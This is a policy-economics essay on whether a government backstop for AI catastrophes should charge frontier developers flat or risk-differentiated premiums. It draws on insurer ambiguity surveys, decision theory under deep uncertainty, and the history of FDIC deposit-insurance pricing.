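Insurers asked to price a risk with disputed odds usually charge more for it. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, brought together surveys of three groups who set prices: actuaries, underwriters at ordinary insurers, and underwriters at reinsurers. One question asked ordinary underwriters for the premium on an underground storage tank that might leak toxic chemicals. The best estimates were a 1 percent chance of a leak and $1 million of damage, so the expected loss was always $10,000. The average answers implied these premiums:

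| | Experts agree on the damage | Damage uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts agree on the probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree about the probability | $27,000 | $32,300 |

Disagreement about the probability alone raised the premium by more than half. For an earthquake with the same expected loss, it added a little under a fifth.

Doubt about the probability of a loss raised actuaries' prices most when the losses could all happen together. The actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computer parts, each with a 1 percent chance of failing and a repair cost of $100. Doubt about that probability raised the median price per part from about $1.05 to $2 when the parts failed independently, and from $1.22 to about $11 when either all of them would fail or none would. A catastrophe caused by a widely used AI model is more like the second case. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in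 *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, had also found that aversion to ambiguity was strongest for unlikely losses, and stronger when people priced insurance as firms than as consumers.

The exact figures are shaky. Between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version of the warranty question, 32 underwriters priced the tank, and only 9 percent of the reinsurance underwriters returned usable answers. But all three groups showed the same pattern.

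Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether insurers price vague expert estimates differently from conflicting ones. They asked 80 American insurers, most of them actuaries, to price a year's cover for houses that each faced a possible $100,000 loss from fire, flood or hurricane. Two modeling firms either agreed on a yearly chance of 1 percent, agreed on a range from 0.5 to 2 percent, or disagreed, with one confident of 0.5 percent and the other of 2 percent. The average premium was $1,281 when the firms agreed on 1 percent, $1,596 (25 percent more) when they agreed on the range, and $1,668 (30 percent more) when they disagreed.

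Much of that increase may come from simple averaging. An insurer who averaged 0.5 and 2 percent would get 1.25 percent, and so an expected loss 25 percent higher than at 1 percent. The team tried to allow for this by subtracting the average expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. With the right figure, the average margin above the expected loss is $857 for vague estimates and $823 for conflicting ones, compared with $632 when the firms agreed on 1 percent. Insurers still seem somewhat averse to ambiguity, though less than the published margins imply.

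Prices under vagueness and conflict did not differ significantly across the three hazards. Conflict raised prices for floods and hurricanes, though not significantly, and lowered them for house fires. This evidence gives a regulator little reason to think that insurance should be priced differently when AI experts openly disagree than when they all accept the same wide range of probabilities.

These insurers responded to ambiguity by adding a margin, which doesn't have to erase the difference between two customers. One actuary in the older surveys multiplied a $100,000 loss by its 35 percent probability, then by 1.25, and wrote "Conf factor" beside the calculation. If a regulator multiplied both developers' expected losses by 1.25, A would still owe half as much as B.

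Underwriters might even charge two developers differently just because one's risk is more ambiguous. If developer A lets inspectors study its safeguards and developer B refuses, B's risk is harder to judge, and the underwriters' answers about storage tanks suggest that B would pay more even if the best estimate were the same for both. Kunreuther and colleagues recommended inspecting tanks for this reason, and also basing rates on the kinds and amounts of material a company stores. A government has less need to charge extra for ambiguity, because it can borrow or tax to cover losses that might make an insurer insolvent. It might still charge secretive developers more to encourage disclosure.

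Reinsurers told interviewers that they would probably cover a risk that experts disagreed about, but at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact, partly because the customer might know it. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, but a government that expects to pay for a catastrophe anyway can't avoid the risk by refusing to sell cover. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* attributes the joint public and private schemes for floods and nuclear accidents partly to insurers' trouble with ambiguity.

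Insurers in these experiments were not asked to price two customers whose relative risk was clear but whose overall level of risk was disputed. The experiments are evidence that ambiguity raises premiums, but they don't settle whether it should lead insurers to charge everyone the same.

### Rules for choosing without odds

Economists have proposed several rules for people who can't put trustworthy probabilities on competing models. Suppose a regulator must choose between a flat and a differentiated premium, and that differentiating costs $60 million a year in assessments and disputes but makes developers careful enough to reduce losses by 8 percent. The total yearly cost then depends on which of two models is right:

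| Premium | Calm model | Alarming model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | $10 million | $1,000 million |
| Differentiated | $69 million | $980 million |

A regulator willing to assign probabilities to the models would calculate the average cost of each premium. It would charge different premiums instead of a uniform one if it gave the alarming model a probability above about 75 percent.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory of maxmin expected utility is for people who have a set of probability estimates and no way of choosing among them. They judge each option by its expected result under the least favorable estimate, then pick the option with the best such result. Here the worst results are a cost of $1,000 million for a flat premium and $980 million for a differentiated one, so the regulator differentiates. The usual objection is that the calm model then has no influence. The regulator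 would still differentiate if doing so cost fifty times as much as a flat premium on the calm model, as long as it saved a dollar on the alarming one.

*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) defines regret as the difference between the highest welfare achievable if a given model is right and the welfare that the chosen option achieves. Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A flat premium has a regret of zero on the calm model and $20 million on the alarming one, while a differentiated premium has a regret of $59 million on the calm model and zero on the alarming one, so the regulator chooses the flat premium. But if differentiation reduced losses by 15 percent instead of 8, the flat premium's largest regret would be $90 million, and the regulator would choose to differentiate.

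Manski prefers this rule because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whichever model is right. However, adding a third option can change how the rule ranks the first two. He also shows that it agrees with the worst-case rule if the best achievable result is the same on every model. That condition holds for the $300 million charge if the regulator cares only about errors in the split, since a perfect split always has an error of zero. Both rules then recommend charging A $125 million and B $175 million if A's risk could be either half of B's or equal to it.

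Manski considers a planner who must give each person in a large population one of two treatments without knowing which is better, and shows that under minimax regret the planner should usually give some people one and some the other. With the costs in the table, about a quarter of developers would face differentiated rates and the rest a flat one. He acknowledges the ethical objection that people who are alike would receive different treatment, and answers that they all had the same chance of each treatment beforehand. A developer that drew the higher rate might not be satisfied with that answer. There are also too few frontier developers for a lottery to make much sense. A more practical compromise is to charge every developer part of the estimated difference. The $125 million and $175 million split does this, since it lies halfway between a flat charge and the full difference.

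Climate economists have already used minimax regret to reach definite recommendations under deep uncertainty. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) did not assume that they knew the correct climate model or how much less a planner should value benefits to later generations. Their analysis still pointed to a fairly low discount rate of 2 percent a year.

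A regulator may also want to take some models less seriously than others without assigning them probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, multiply each model's regret by a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights don't have to add up to one. In the example where A has half of B's risk under one model and double under another, an equal split was best. If the second model gets half the weight of the first, the best split becomes about $133 million for A and $167 million for B. Opposing models therefore lead to an equal charge only if the regulator takes them equally seriously.

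Their theory also allows for the possibility that every model is wrong, which may be decision theory's best case for uniformity. They propose setting bounds on how bad the results could be in this "residual" state. In the earlier case, the models put A's risk at half of B's or equal to it. If the regulator adds a residual state in which A could be anything from a quarter as dangerous as B to four times as dangerous, A's correct charge in that state would lie between $60 million and $240 million. If the regulator gives this state a quarter of the weight of the others, A's best charge rises only from $125 million to $128 million. If it gives the state full weight, A's best charge rises to $150 million, the same as B's.

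So deep uncertainty can justify charging every company the same premium, but only if the regulator gives as much weight to the possibility that all its models are wrong as it gives to the models themselves, and thinks they could be equally wrong in either direction. That may be reasonable when the only evidence of safety is a company's promises. It is much harder to defend when one company has a safeguard that another lacks and nobody can explain how the safeguard would make the first company more dangerous.

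### Is the flat rate the status quo?

The decision rule most favorable to a flat rate is probably the one in Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). Bewley dropped the usual assumption that people can rank every pair of options. Under his rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability estimate the person takes seriously. When the estimates disagree about which option is better, the person keeps the status quo under Bewley's inertia assumption. In the cost example, a differentiated premium is better on the alarming model and worse on the calm one, so a regulator that already had a flat premium would keep it.

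A regulator that already had a differentiated premium would also keep it, because the flat one isn't better on both models either. The rule therefore favors whatever policy is already in place. No country currently charges frontier developers for a catastrophe backstop, so that policy is no premium at all. A regulator that strictly followed the rule might never introduce one, since both kinds of premium could look like a waste of money under a model in which the danger is near zero.

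The flat rate therefore needs another reason to be the default. Nobody has any experience with a flat premium for AI, so it doesn't merit the deference that old rules sometimes deserve because the people who chose them may have known something their successors have forgotten. Simplicity is a better reason, although the regulator still has to choose an exposure base, and that choice can shift tens of millions of dollars between developers. The strongest reason is probably that fairness requires an official who singles out a company to explain why. But a flat rate can also burden a particular company. If A has half of B's risk under every model, then a flat rate overcharges A by $50 million under every model, and A could fairly ask for an explanation too.

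In that case even Bewley's rule would require the regulator to give up the flat rate, because charging A $100 million is more accurate on every model. The models' estimates don't have to match exactly. If their estimates of A's correct charge range from $100 million to $140 million, lowering the charge from $150 million to $140 million is an improvement on all of them. A further cut would be an improvement on some models but not others, so Bewley's rule would leave the charge at $140 million. A regulator could therefore defer heavily to the flat rate and still give A a discount, as long as A ranks below B on every model it takes seriously.

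Deferring to the status quo also has a drawback that none of these calculations includes. Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that it can prevent a society from learning whether a new policy works. A regulator that kept a flat rate until it had proof that developers respond to different rates would never observe how they respond.

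## What is lost if the premium is flat, and what if the differences are wrong?

Charging the wrong rates moves money between developers and also distorts their incentives. A flat rate leaves them little to gain by becoming safer, while badly designed differences in rates can reward them for merely looking safe.

### The safeguard that nobody buys

Suppose six equal developers each have an expected loss of $60 million a year, and one of them could halve its own with a safeguard that costs $20 million a year. The safeguard would save the country $10 million a year on net. If the regulator charges every developer its own expected loss, that developer's premium falls by $30 million, so it buys the safeguard. Under a flat rate, all six developers share the saving. Total expected losses fall from $360 million to $330 million, so each developer pays $55 million instead of $60 million. The developer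 would be spending $20 million to save $5 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

If it bought the safeguard anyway, it would pay $55 million for cover worth $30 million. The other $25 million would subsidize its five rivals, each of which would pay $5 million less than its expected loss.

All six developers would be better off if they all bought the safeguard. Each would pay $30 million for cover and $20 million for the safeguard, or $50 million instead of $60 million. But if five have already bought it, the flat premium is $35 million, and the sixth would spend $20 million on the safeguard to lower its premium by only $5 million, to $30 million. Under a flat rate, a developer recovers only its own share of any reduction in losses, so this safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had at least two thirds of the industry's exposure.

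Charging half of the estimated difference worked well as a compromise when the regulator was unsure of the ranking, but it works less well here because the developer would save $17.5 million, less than the safeguard costs. The regulator would have to pass on at least 60 percent of the difference for the saving to cover that cost.

A flat rate does give developers a better reason to share what they learn. Suppose rivals could copy a safeguard for almost nothing. If its inventor kept it secret, a flat premium would fall by $5 million. If the other five developers used it too, everyone's premium would fall to $30 million. With individual premiums, the inventor saves $30 million whether or not it shares the safeguard, and it might prefer its rivals to go on paying more. This matters because *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists benefits that spill over to rivals among the reasons frontier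 developers do too little safety research. But the advantage disappears if the safeguard would cost each rival more than $5 million a year, since that is all a rival would save on its flat premium by installing it.

Economists worked out most of these arguments while studying deposit insurance, a government promise to repay customers if their bank fails. American banks paid a flat rate for it until 1993. In *Modernizing the Financial System* (1991), the Treasury Department expected flat rates to make bank failures more frequent and more costly, and risky banks to outgrow cautious ones. It didn't expect every bank to become as risky as possible, because a bank's owners and uninsured creditors still lose money when it fails, and regulators can order it to change its practices.

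A flat rate probably did more damage in banking than it would in AI. Without insurance, depositors would demand higher interest from a risky bank, and insurance removes that restraint. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no way to charge the developer for the risk, so insurance would remove little restraint of this kind. If a backstop left developers liable, a flat premium would mainly miss a chance to make them more careful.

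The American nuclear program charged plants different indemnity fees, but the fees gave operators little reason to take care. The government set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this can't have encouraged care in anything except the choice of plant size, which operators made at the design stage. An operator that trained its staff better paid the same fee as before, although federal safety rules gave it other reasons to train them.

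A premium based on computing power would have the same weakness. A developer could reduce its bill by training a smaller model, but not by improving the safeguards on a large one. Trout recommends charging a fee for each training run based on its computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, with risk estimates from a survey of experts. In his sample question, the experts estimate how likely a disaster is for "an AI trained on compute x". Unless they also considered each developer's safeguards, the fee would track scale much as the nuclear fee tracked power output.

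### The certificate that everyone buys

Now suppose the regulator gives a $15 million discount to any developer that holds a particular certificate. The certificate costs $10 million a year in audits and paperwork and doesn't lower the risk. A developer that buys it gains $5 million, while the country wastes $10 million.

| Purchase | Saving on the premium | Result for the developer | Result for the country |
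| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard, individual premium | $30 million | Gains $10 million | Gains $10 million |
| Safeguard, flat premium | $5 million | Loses $15 million | Gains $10 million |
| Certificate, with discount | $15 million | Gains $5 million | Loses $10 million |
| Certificate, flat premium | Nothing | Loses $10 million | Loses $10 million |

If all six developers buy the certificate, they waste $60 million a year. The country forgoes the same amount if a flat rate leads all six to do without the safeguard. With these numbers, the two errors are equally bad, so it might seem that rates should differ whenever a discount is more likely than not to reward a real safeguard.

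That ignores the developers' freedom to choose what they buy. If the regulator can't tell the safeguard from the certificate and gives a $30 million discount for either, every developer will choose the certificate because it is $10 million cheaper. The safeguard becomes the better purchase only if, more than a third of the time, inspectors recognize that the certificate is worthless and refuse the discount. Inspectors can meet that threshold without being very good, but they have to look beyond the paperwork. Trout reports that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers who encouraged their customers to check boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

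Developers might also tell the regulator less. American bank examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5, and one proposal would have tied premiums to those ratings. The Treasury Department warned that this would make examinations more adversarial and that bankers would probably reveal less. Examiners would also have to follow uniform procedures, leaving them less room for judgment. Even under a flat rate, examinations often showed that banks had understated their problems. A regulator of frontier AI would depend heavily on developers' own tests and reports of near misses. If reporting a near miss raises the premium, a developer has a reason not to look for near misses, and the regulator learns less about the overall risk.

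Discounts for certificates could put new developers at a disadvantage because a certificate has fixed costs. The $15 million discount is a quarter of a $60 million premium. An entrant with a tenth of the exposure and equally good safeguards would start from a $6 million premium and save only $1.5 million. It wouldn't spend $10 million on a certificate to get that discount, so it would pay a third more in premiums per request than its established rivals. A private insurer that overcharged a safe customer might lose it to a competitor, but banks had no other insurer to turn to, which the Treasury gave as one reason to keep penalties modest.

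Differences in rates could also mislead the public. The Treasury expected analysts and journalists to use risk-based premiums to list the riskiest banks, and thought that fear of this publicity might deter risk-taking in the long run. But if the regulator has ranked two AI developers in the wrong order, a hospital might take an official discount as a sign of safety and switch to the more dangerous developer, a mistake it could not make under a flat rate.

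Random errors in a safety score mostly weaken the incentive to improve, but systematic errors can reverse it. In *Alternative Methods for Assessing Risk-Based Deposit-Insurance Premiums* (1986), James Thomson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland warned that systematic errors could make risk-adjusted premiums less accurate and less effective than flat ones. He cited the economist David Pyle, who argued that such errors might encourage banks to take more risk. If a regulator's score counted only protections against terrorists, for example, a developer could fund more of them by dismissing the staff who work on keeping its systems under control. This would lower its premium even though it might make the developer more dangerous.

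### When developers know more than the regulator

Paul Horvitz argued against risk-related deposit insurance premiums in 1983. As the Treasury summarizes one of his arguments, a premium that rises only after a bank's loans have gone bad comes too late to discourage the bank from making them. The Treasury replied that a banker who expects a later penalty will allow for it when deciding whether to lend. Detecting trouble early was difficult, though. One model used 1983 data to label about 20 percent of banks as high-risk. That group included about 90 percent of the banks that failed in 1984, but only about 60 percent of those that failed in 1985.

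Horvitz preferred to make banks borrow from investors who would be repaid only after depositors if the bank failed. These investors don't share in the profits when a bank's gamble succeeds, so they have good reason to discourage risky bets.

The Treasury's reply to Horvitz is weaker for AI. A bank with bad loans often survives long enough to pay a higher premium. A developer that causes a catastrophe may go bankrupt, and then next year's rate won't matter to it. Later penalties would deter it only if they applied to warning signs, such as a model helping someone plan an attack that the police stopped.

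Another approach is to let customers sort themselves. Car insurers do this by charging less to drivers who accept a larger deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Careful drivers are more likely to accept because they expect to pay it less often. A deposit insurer could offer a lower premium to banks that hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992), in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, concluded that this can't produce risk-based prices that also keep banks honest about their risk in a competitive, deregulated market unless the government subsidizes deposits. They made an exception for an insurer that minds risk less than anyone else in the economy.

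Suppose one developer has an expected loss of $30 million and another $60 million, and only the developers know which is which. If each is charged its own expected loss, the riskier one can pose as the safer and get $60 million of cover for $30 million. To prevent this, the regulator must either give up $30 million to reward honesty or attach a condition to the low price that costs the riskier developer at least that much. Craine (1995), in *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance and Bank Charter Policy*, explains that the impossibility result assumes banks earn no rent, meaning profit above the normal return, and hold assets that outsiders can't value. Firms that earn rent can meet costly conditions and stay in business.

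The result probably doesn't make fair premiums for AI impossible. Outsiders do find it hard to judge a frontier developer's safeguards, but the industry has only a handful of developers and costs billions to enter, so it is far from perfectly competitive. Those developers may well earn rent, even if they spend it on the next model. The exception might apply too, since a government can spread a loss over millions of taxpayers.

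Freixas and Rochet (1995), in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, replied that fair premiums are possible in a model where banks have a real economic reason to manage deposits. But they found that fair premiums are never desirable when banks know more than the insurer. Separating good banks from bad ones has a cost, and the best schedule of premiums balances that cost against the unfair competition that subsidies create, so some cross-subsidy can be worth accepting. This result is the best support in this literature for a flatter rate, though it doesn't imply a completely flat one.

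Freixas and Gabillon (1996), in *Optimal Regulation of a Fully Insured Deposit Banking System*, worked out how premiums should vary between banks. If the regulator knows how good each bank is at making loans, every bank should pay its expected loss. If the regulator knows only how ability varies across the industry, the weaker banks should all pay the same fairly high premium, while stronger banks pay less in return for holding more capital. The industry as a whole receives a subsidy. The model assumes that public money has a social cost and that banks can't change how volatile their loans are. Two of the model's assumptions don't suit AI. Five or six developers are too few for a regulator to learn how safety varies across the industry, and developers can change how dangerous they are, which is the main reason to vary their premiums.

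Letting firms choose could still help a regulator that can't rank them by risk. Suppose it takes $15 million off the yearly premium of any developer that agrees to bear an extra $1 billion of a catastrophe's cost. A developer that knows its yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent expects this to cost $10 million a year, so it accepts. One that knows its chance is 2 percent expects to lose $20 million a year, so it declines. The regulator has charged them different rates without ranking them. *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance under Adverse Selection* (Niinimäki, 2003) likewise reaches fair premiums by having the insurer offer full cover to risky banks and partial cover to safe ones.

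This works only if developers know their own chances of causing a catastrophe. They know more than a regulator about their safeguards and accidents, but probably not much more about the odds of a catastrophe. Trout thinks overconfidence is common among the founders of AI companies, and an overconfident founder would take the $15 million however dangerous the company was. So would a company that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it, because it would not expect to pay the additional $1 billion it promised. The regulator would therefore have to make developers set that money aside in advance.

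*State-Contingent Regulatory Mechanisms and Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance* (Nagarajan and Sealey, 1998) proposes avoiding subsidies by settling each bank's premium afterwards, based on how the bank performed relative to the market. This method would do little for AI until something went wrong, because developers without losses would all appear to have done equally well.

A fair premium might not make developers safer either. In Craine's model, the insurer correctly predicts how much risk a bank will take and charges for it, but can't observe the bank's actual choice, so being more careful than predicted doesn't lower the bank's premium. Fair pricing ends the subsidy but leaves the excessive risk in place. Craine's solution is to let institutions take insured deposits if they hold only assets anyone can value. A government couldn't easily copy this for AI, because it would probably pay for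 a disaster caused by an opaque model even if that model were uninsured.

Kupiec and O'Brien (1998), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, object that all such models simplify banks too much, often by letting them choose only between one safe and one risky asset. When Kupiec and O'Brien modeled banks with more varied loans and made raising capital costly, the regulator needed to know about as much as a bank insider to set the best terms. Banks also had a reason to disguise risky investments, or to switch to them once the insurer had set the premium. Similarly, an AI developer could loosen its filters a month after its yearly assessment.

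### How much a premium could change developers' behavior

Some of the best evidence that premiums change behavior comes from a period when two US federal funds charged different rates for the same deposit insurance. *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry 2024) studies this period, the six quarters from mid-1995 to the end of 1996. The fund that mainly covered banks had reached its legal target and cut its rates, while the one that covered savings institutions hadn't, so similar institutions paid different amounts. The fund for banks had also cut its rates most for its safest members, which gave its risky banks more to gain by becoming safer.

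Institutions with more to gain from becoming safer, or from staying safe, were more likely to do so. Shoukry, who works for the agency that sets the premiums, concludes that fairly small differences between them may be enough to reduce moral hazard. But institutions that simply paid more replaced some deposits with loans on which they owed no premium, and they held less cash and lent more to recover the expense. Some that had deposits in both funds moved deposits to the cheaper one. AI developers could avoid charges in similar ways. If the regulator charged for the computing power used in training, a developer could train a smaller model and let it use more computing power to answer each question.

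Though small, the differences in rates were large compared with profits. Paying the higher rate instead of the lower one cost the savings institutions about $1.4 billion a year, or 18 percent of their 1994 pretax income. The $30 million saving in the safeguard example would be 0.15 percent of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost fifty times as much. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, releasing it a week late would cost about $190 million in sales, more than six times the $30 million saving. Trout describes the competition for market share as an existential race, and a company that fears losing that race may accept a higher premium without changing its plans.

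The disagreement about the overall level of risk therefore matters for developers' incentives, even though it needn't affect how the regulator splits the bill. If the backstop has a 1 percent yearly chance of paying out $500 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, and each of six equal developers owes about $830 million. A developer that halved its risk would save more than $400 million a year, enough to pay for the safeguard and a two-week delay. If the chance is one in 10,000, the same improvement would save about $4 million. A regulator that believed the lower estimate could increase the discount, but it would then be paying developers more than the reduction in risk was worth.

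Trout lists several ways besides price for an insurer to influence its customers, including inspecting them, refusing cover, enforcing safety codes and paying for research. He thinks a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers, would have the best chance of reducing harm. In its 1990 report to Congress, *A Study of the Desirability and Feasibility of a Risk-Based Deposit Insurance*, the FDIC, the American deposit insurer, recommended risk-based premiums but said they couldn't replace supervision or adequate capital. On the lower estimates of risk, a discount could persuade a developer to keep better records or admit outside testers, which costs little and needn't delay a release, but it probably wouldn't persuade the developer to postpone its next model by a month.

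## How have insurers set different rates with few losses to learn from?

American deposit insurance has the longest record of an insurer learning to charge different rates. The FDIC charged every bank the same rate for almost sixty years, then introduced different rates and rebuilt the system several times. Twice it had too few bank failures to base rates on and had to use something else. Nuclear and fire insurers have relied more on engineers, who inspect a plant or a town before a loss occurs.

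### Sixty years at one rate

Congress had seventy years of bank failures to learn from when it chose a flat rate for deposit insurance, so the flat rate did not come from a lack of data. Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*, explain that the 1933 law creating the agency required it to charge a uniform rate. Banks paid about 8.3 cents a year per $100 of deposits. According to Bloecher, Seale and Vilim (2003), in *Options for Pricing Federal Deposit Insurance*, that rate would have covered the losses on deposits in banks that failed between 1865 and 1934, excluding the crisis years.

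Leaving out the worst years is a dangerous way to price a catastrophe, though it worked for the FDIC for decades. According to the FDIC's *Options Paper August 2000* (2000), premiums and investment income roughly covered the system's costs until 1989, even though banks got part of their premiums back in good times. After a wave of failures, banks would have had to pay about 62 cents per $100 to cover 1991's losses from that year's premiums alone. Charging every bank the same rate had not protected the FDIC from misjudging the overall level of risk.

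### Nine groups and a narrow range

In 1991 Congress ordered the FDIC to base premiums on risk. From 1993 the agency sorted banks into nine groups by how much capital they had and by the rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) that examiners gave them. Some years later the FDIC used data from 1985 to 2000 to check how often banks in each group had failed within five years, placing banks from before 1993 in the groups they would have belonged to. The table gives each group's original premium per $100 of deposits and its five-year failure rate.

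| Capital | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized | 23 cents, 0.77% | 26 cents, 2.67% | 29 cents, 6.78% |
| Adequately capitalized | 26 cents, 2.03% | 29 cents, 5.51% | 30 cents, 14.43% |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 cents, 2.30% | 30 cents, 7.10% | 31 cents, 28.84% |

Failure rates rise along every row and down every column, so both measures helped to separate safer banks from riskier ones. Banks in the worst group failed 37 times as often as those in the best group but paid premiums only 35 percent higher. If each failure cost the FDIC 20 cents per dollar of deposits, the expected annual loss per $100 of deposits would be about 3 cents for the best group and about $1.15 for the worst. The best group paid 20 cents more than its expected loss, and the worst group paid 84 cents less.

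The FDIC kept the range of rates narrow mostly for reasons other than doubt about its ranking of banks. The law required an average rate of 23 cents until the FDIC had rebuilt its fund, and since most banks were in the best group, that group had to pay about the average. A much higher rate for the weakest banks could have made some of them fail, causing the losses the premium was supposed to cover. The FDIC considered the narrow range a reasonable first step.

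The fear that a high premium will cause the failure it insures against has no close parallel in AI. A high premium might bankrupt a struggling developer, but that wouldn't start an epidemic or shut down a power grid. At worst, the developer might dismiss its safety staff to save money. The narrow range of premiums in 1993 is therefore weak support for a narrow range in AI, and even weaker support for a flat rate.

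The ranking contained a small mistake. Undercapitalized banks with good ratings paid 29 cents, yet they failed less often than well-capitalized banks rated 3, which paid 26. On average, only about one bank in 2,000 was undercapitalized with a good rating, so that group's failure rate is uncertain. An insurer that divides its customers into many groups soon has some that are too small for it to check whether their rates are right.

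Congress then made premiums nearly uniform again. Under a 1996 law, the FDIC could not charge well-capitalized, highly rated banks once its fund had reached a target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits. For about ten years, some 95 percent of banks paid nothing. A bank with $100 billion in deposits and complicated risks could pay nothing, just like the smallest and most cautious local bank. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks holding $262 billion in deposits had never paid a premium.

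### Downgrades in place of failures

Banks had almost stopped failing by the time the FDIC looked for a better way to rank them. Bloecher and colleagues tested a model that used banks' accounts to estimate a bank's chance of failing within five years. They divided highly rated banks into three equal groups by estimated risk. The riskiest third failed most often, but after 1992 failures were so rare that the other two thirds were hard to tell apart. So the team also counted downgrades, in which examiners lower a bank's rating.

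Bloecher and colleagues also separated relative risk from the level of risk. They wanted to rank banks, and they set aside how much each should pay in absolute terms. They rejected strictly actuarial rates as impractical, mainly because such rates could bankrupt the riskiest banks.

In 2006, Congress lifted the ban on charging good banks. The FDIC merged its nine groups into four, combining those with similar failure rates, and from 2007 charged the three riskier groups 10, 28 and 43 cents. Most banks were in the safest group and paid between 5 and 7 cents. There had been too few recent failures to model failure directly, so the FDIC placed small banks within that range by estimating, from 1984 to 2005 data, how a bank's accounts and ratings affected its chance of a downgrade to 3 or worse within a year.

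The model produced a formula that any banker could use. In the version in the FDIC's *Assessments* (2010), a proposed rule, the premium starts at 9.861 cents per $100. It rises by 1.074 cents for every percentage point of the bank's assets in seriously overdue loans and similar bad assets, and by 1.095 cents for every point on the average examination rating. It falls by 0.764 cents for every percentage point of income relative to risk-weighted assets, and four other ratios also enter the sum. A bank with an average rating of 1.6, 1 percent of its assets in bad loans, and ordinary values for the other ratios might pay 11.8 cents, within an allowed range of 10 to 14. If its bad loans doubled, it would pay about 12.9 cents.

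A downgrade costs the FDIC nothing in itself. It was a defensible substitute for failure because the FDIC already knew that poorly rated banks failed much more often. Later failures also supported the choice. Garnett and colleagues divide the banks in the safest group into quarters by the premium they paid between 2007 and 2012, and report how many failed within five years:

| Group | Failed within five years |
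| --- | --- |
| Safest group, lowest-paying quarter | 0.51% |
| Safest group, second quarter | 0.83% |
| Safest group, third quarter | 1.99% |
| Safest group, highest-paying quarter | 4.57% |
| Second group | 4.82% |
| Third group | 13.09% |
| Riskiest group | 60.60% |

Within the safest group, the quarter of banks that paid the highest premiums failed nine times as often as the quarter that paid the lowest. Their premiums had differed by at most 2 cents at first, and by 4 cents from 2009. The FDIC's historical data had supported a difference of about 4 cents from the start, but the FDIC chose 2 because it had never charged its best banks a range of rates, and a narrower range made premiums easier to predict. In this case, unlike in 1993, the FDIC narrowed the differences partly out of caution about its own method, though it still charged different rates.

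New banks had no record on which to base a rate, as would be true of any new AI developer. In 1993 the FDIC treated them as well capitalized for their first half-year of premiums, reasoning that regulators had just examined their applications. It later found that new banks failed more often than established ones, and from 2007 it charged those in the safest group that group's highest rate for their first five years. Each new bank still lacked a record, but the FDIC moved from favorable to unfavorable treatment because it had new evidence about new banks as a class.

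The FDIC also made some adjustments by reasoning about how a bank failure works. Secured borrowing raises the FDIC's loss because secured lenders take the assets that back their loans before the FDIC recovers anything. Long-term unsecured borrowing lowers the loss because those bondholders are paid only after depositors. From 2009, a bank with a lot of secured debt could be charged up to 50% more, and one with long-term unsecured debt could save up to 5 cents per $100. The legal order of repayment would have made the direction of these adjustments clear even if no bank had ever failed, but their size still required judgment.

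### Ranking large banks by expert judgment

The 2008 crisis showed that the examination ratings and bond credit ratings the FDIC used to set large banks' insurance premiums had often reacted too slowly as conditions got worse. The FDIC wanted measures that would identify risks when banks took them on, but it had few failures of large banks to learn from. In late 2010, only 110 of the 7,770 insured institutions were in the large category, generally those with at least $10 billion in assets. More small banks had failed, but the FDIC thought that using their failures to set premiums would misprice insurance for large banks.

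The FDIC used its own analysts' opinions to rank the large banks by risk as of the end of 2009. The analysts relied mostly on a program through which the agency monitors such banks, and they put any bank that had failed or received significant government support at the riskiest end of the ranking. The agency then looked for measures from 2005 to 2008 that predicted the ranking, and weighted each largely by how strongly it did so. With 2006 data, these measures predicted the 2009 ranking more than twice as well as those in the older method.

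The FDIC's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing* (2011) turned these measures into a scorecard. Each measure becomes a score from 0 (safest) to 100 (riskiest). A bank whose capital is at least 13 percent of its assets scores 0 on that measure, one with 6 percent or less scores 100, and one with 6.98 percent scores 86. Most of the cutoffs came from the range of values among large banks between 2000 and 2009. The scorecard then combines three parts, as in the rule's example of an imaginary Bank A:

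| Part of the scorecard | Weight | Bank A's score | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examination ratings | 30% | 50.60 | 15.18 |
| Ability to withstand losses on loans and other assets | 50% | 91.90 | 45.95 |
| Ability to withstand a loss of funding | 20% | 48.96 | 9.79 |
| Performance score | | | 70.92 |

The FDIC multiplies this result by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that reflects how much a failure would cost it. Bank A's factor is about 1.2, so its total score is about 85. Total scores run from 30 to 90, and the rate rises faster near the top of that range. With rates from 5 to 35 cents per $100, Bank A would pay about 30 cents. Some banks wanted the cost of failure to count for more, but the FDIC had never used such a measure and preferred to limit its effect until it had studied the measure further. This resembles charging part of an estimated difference when the estimate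 is doubtful.

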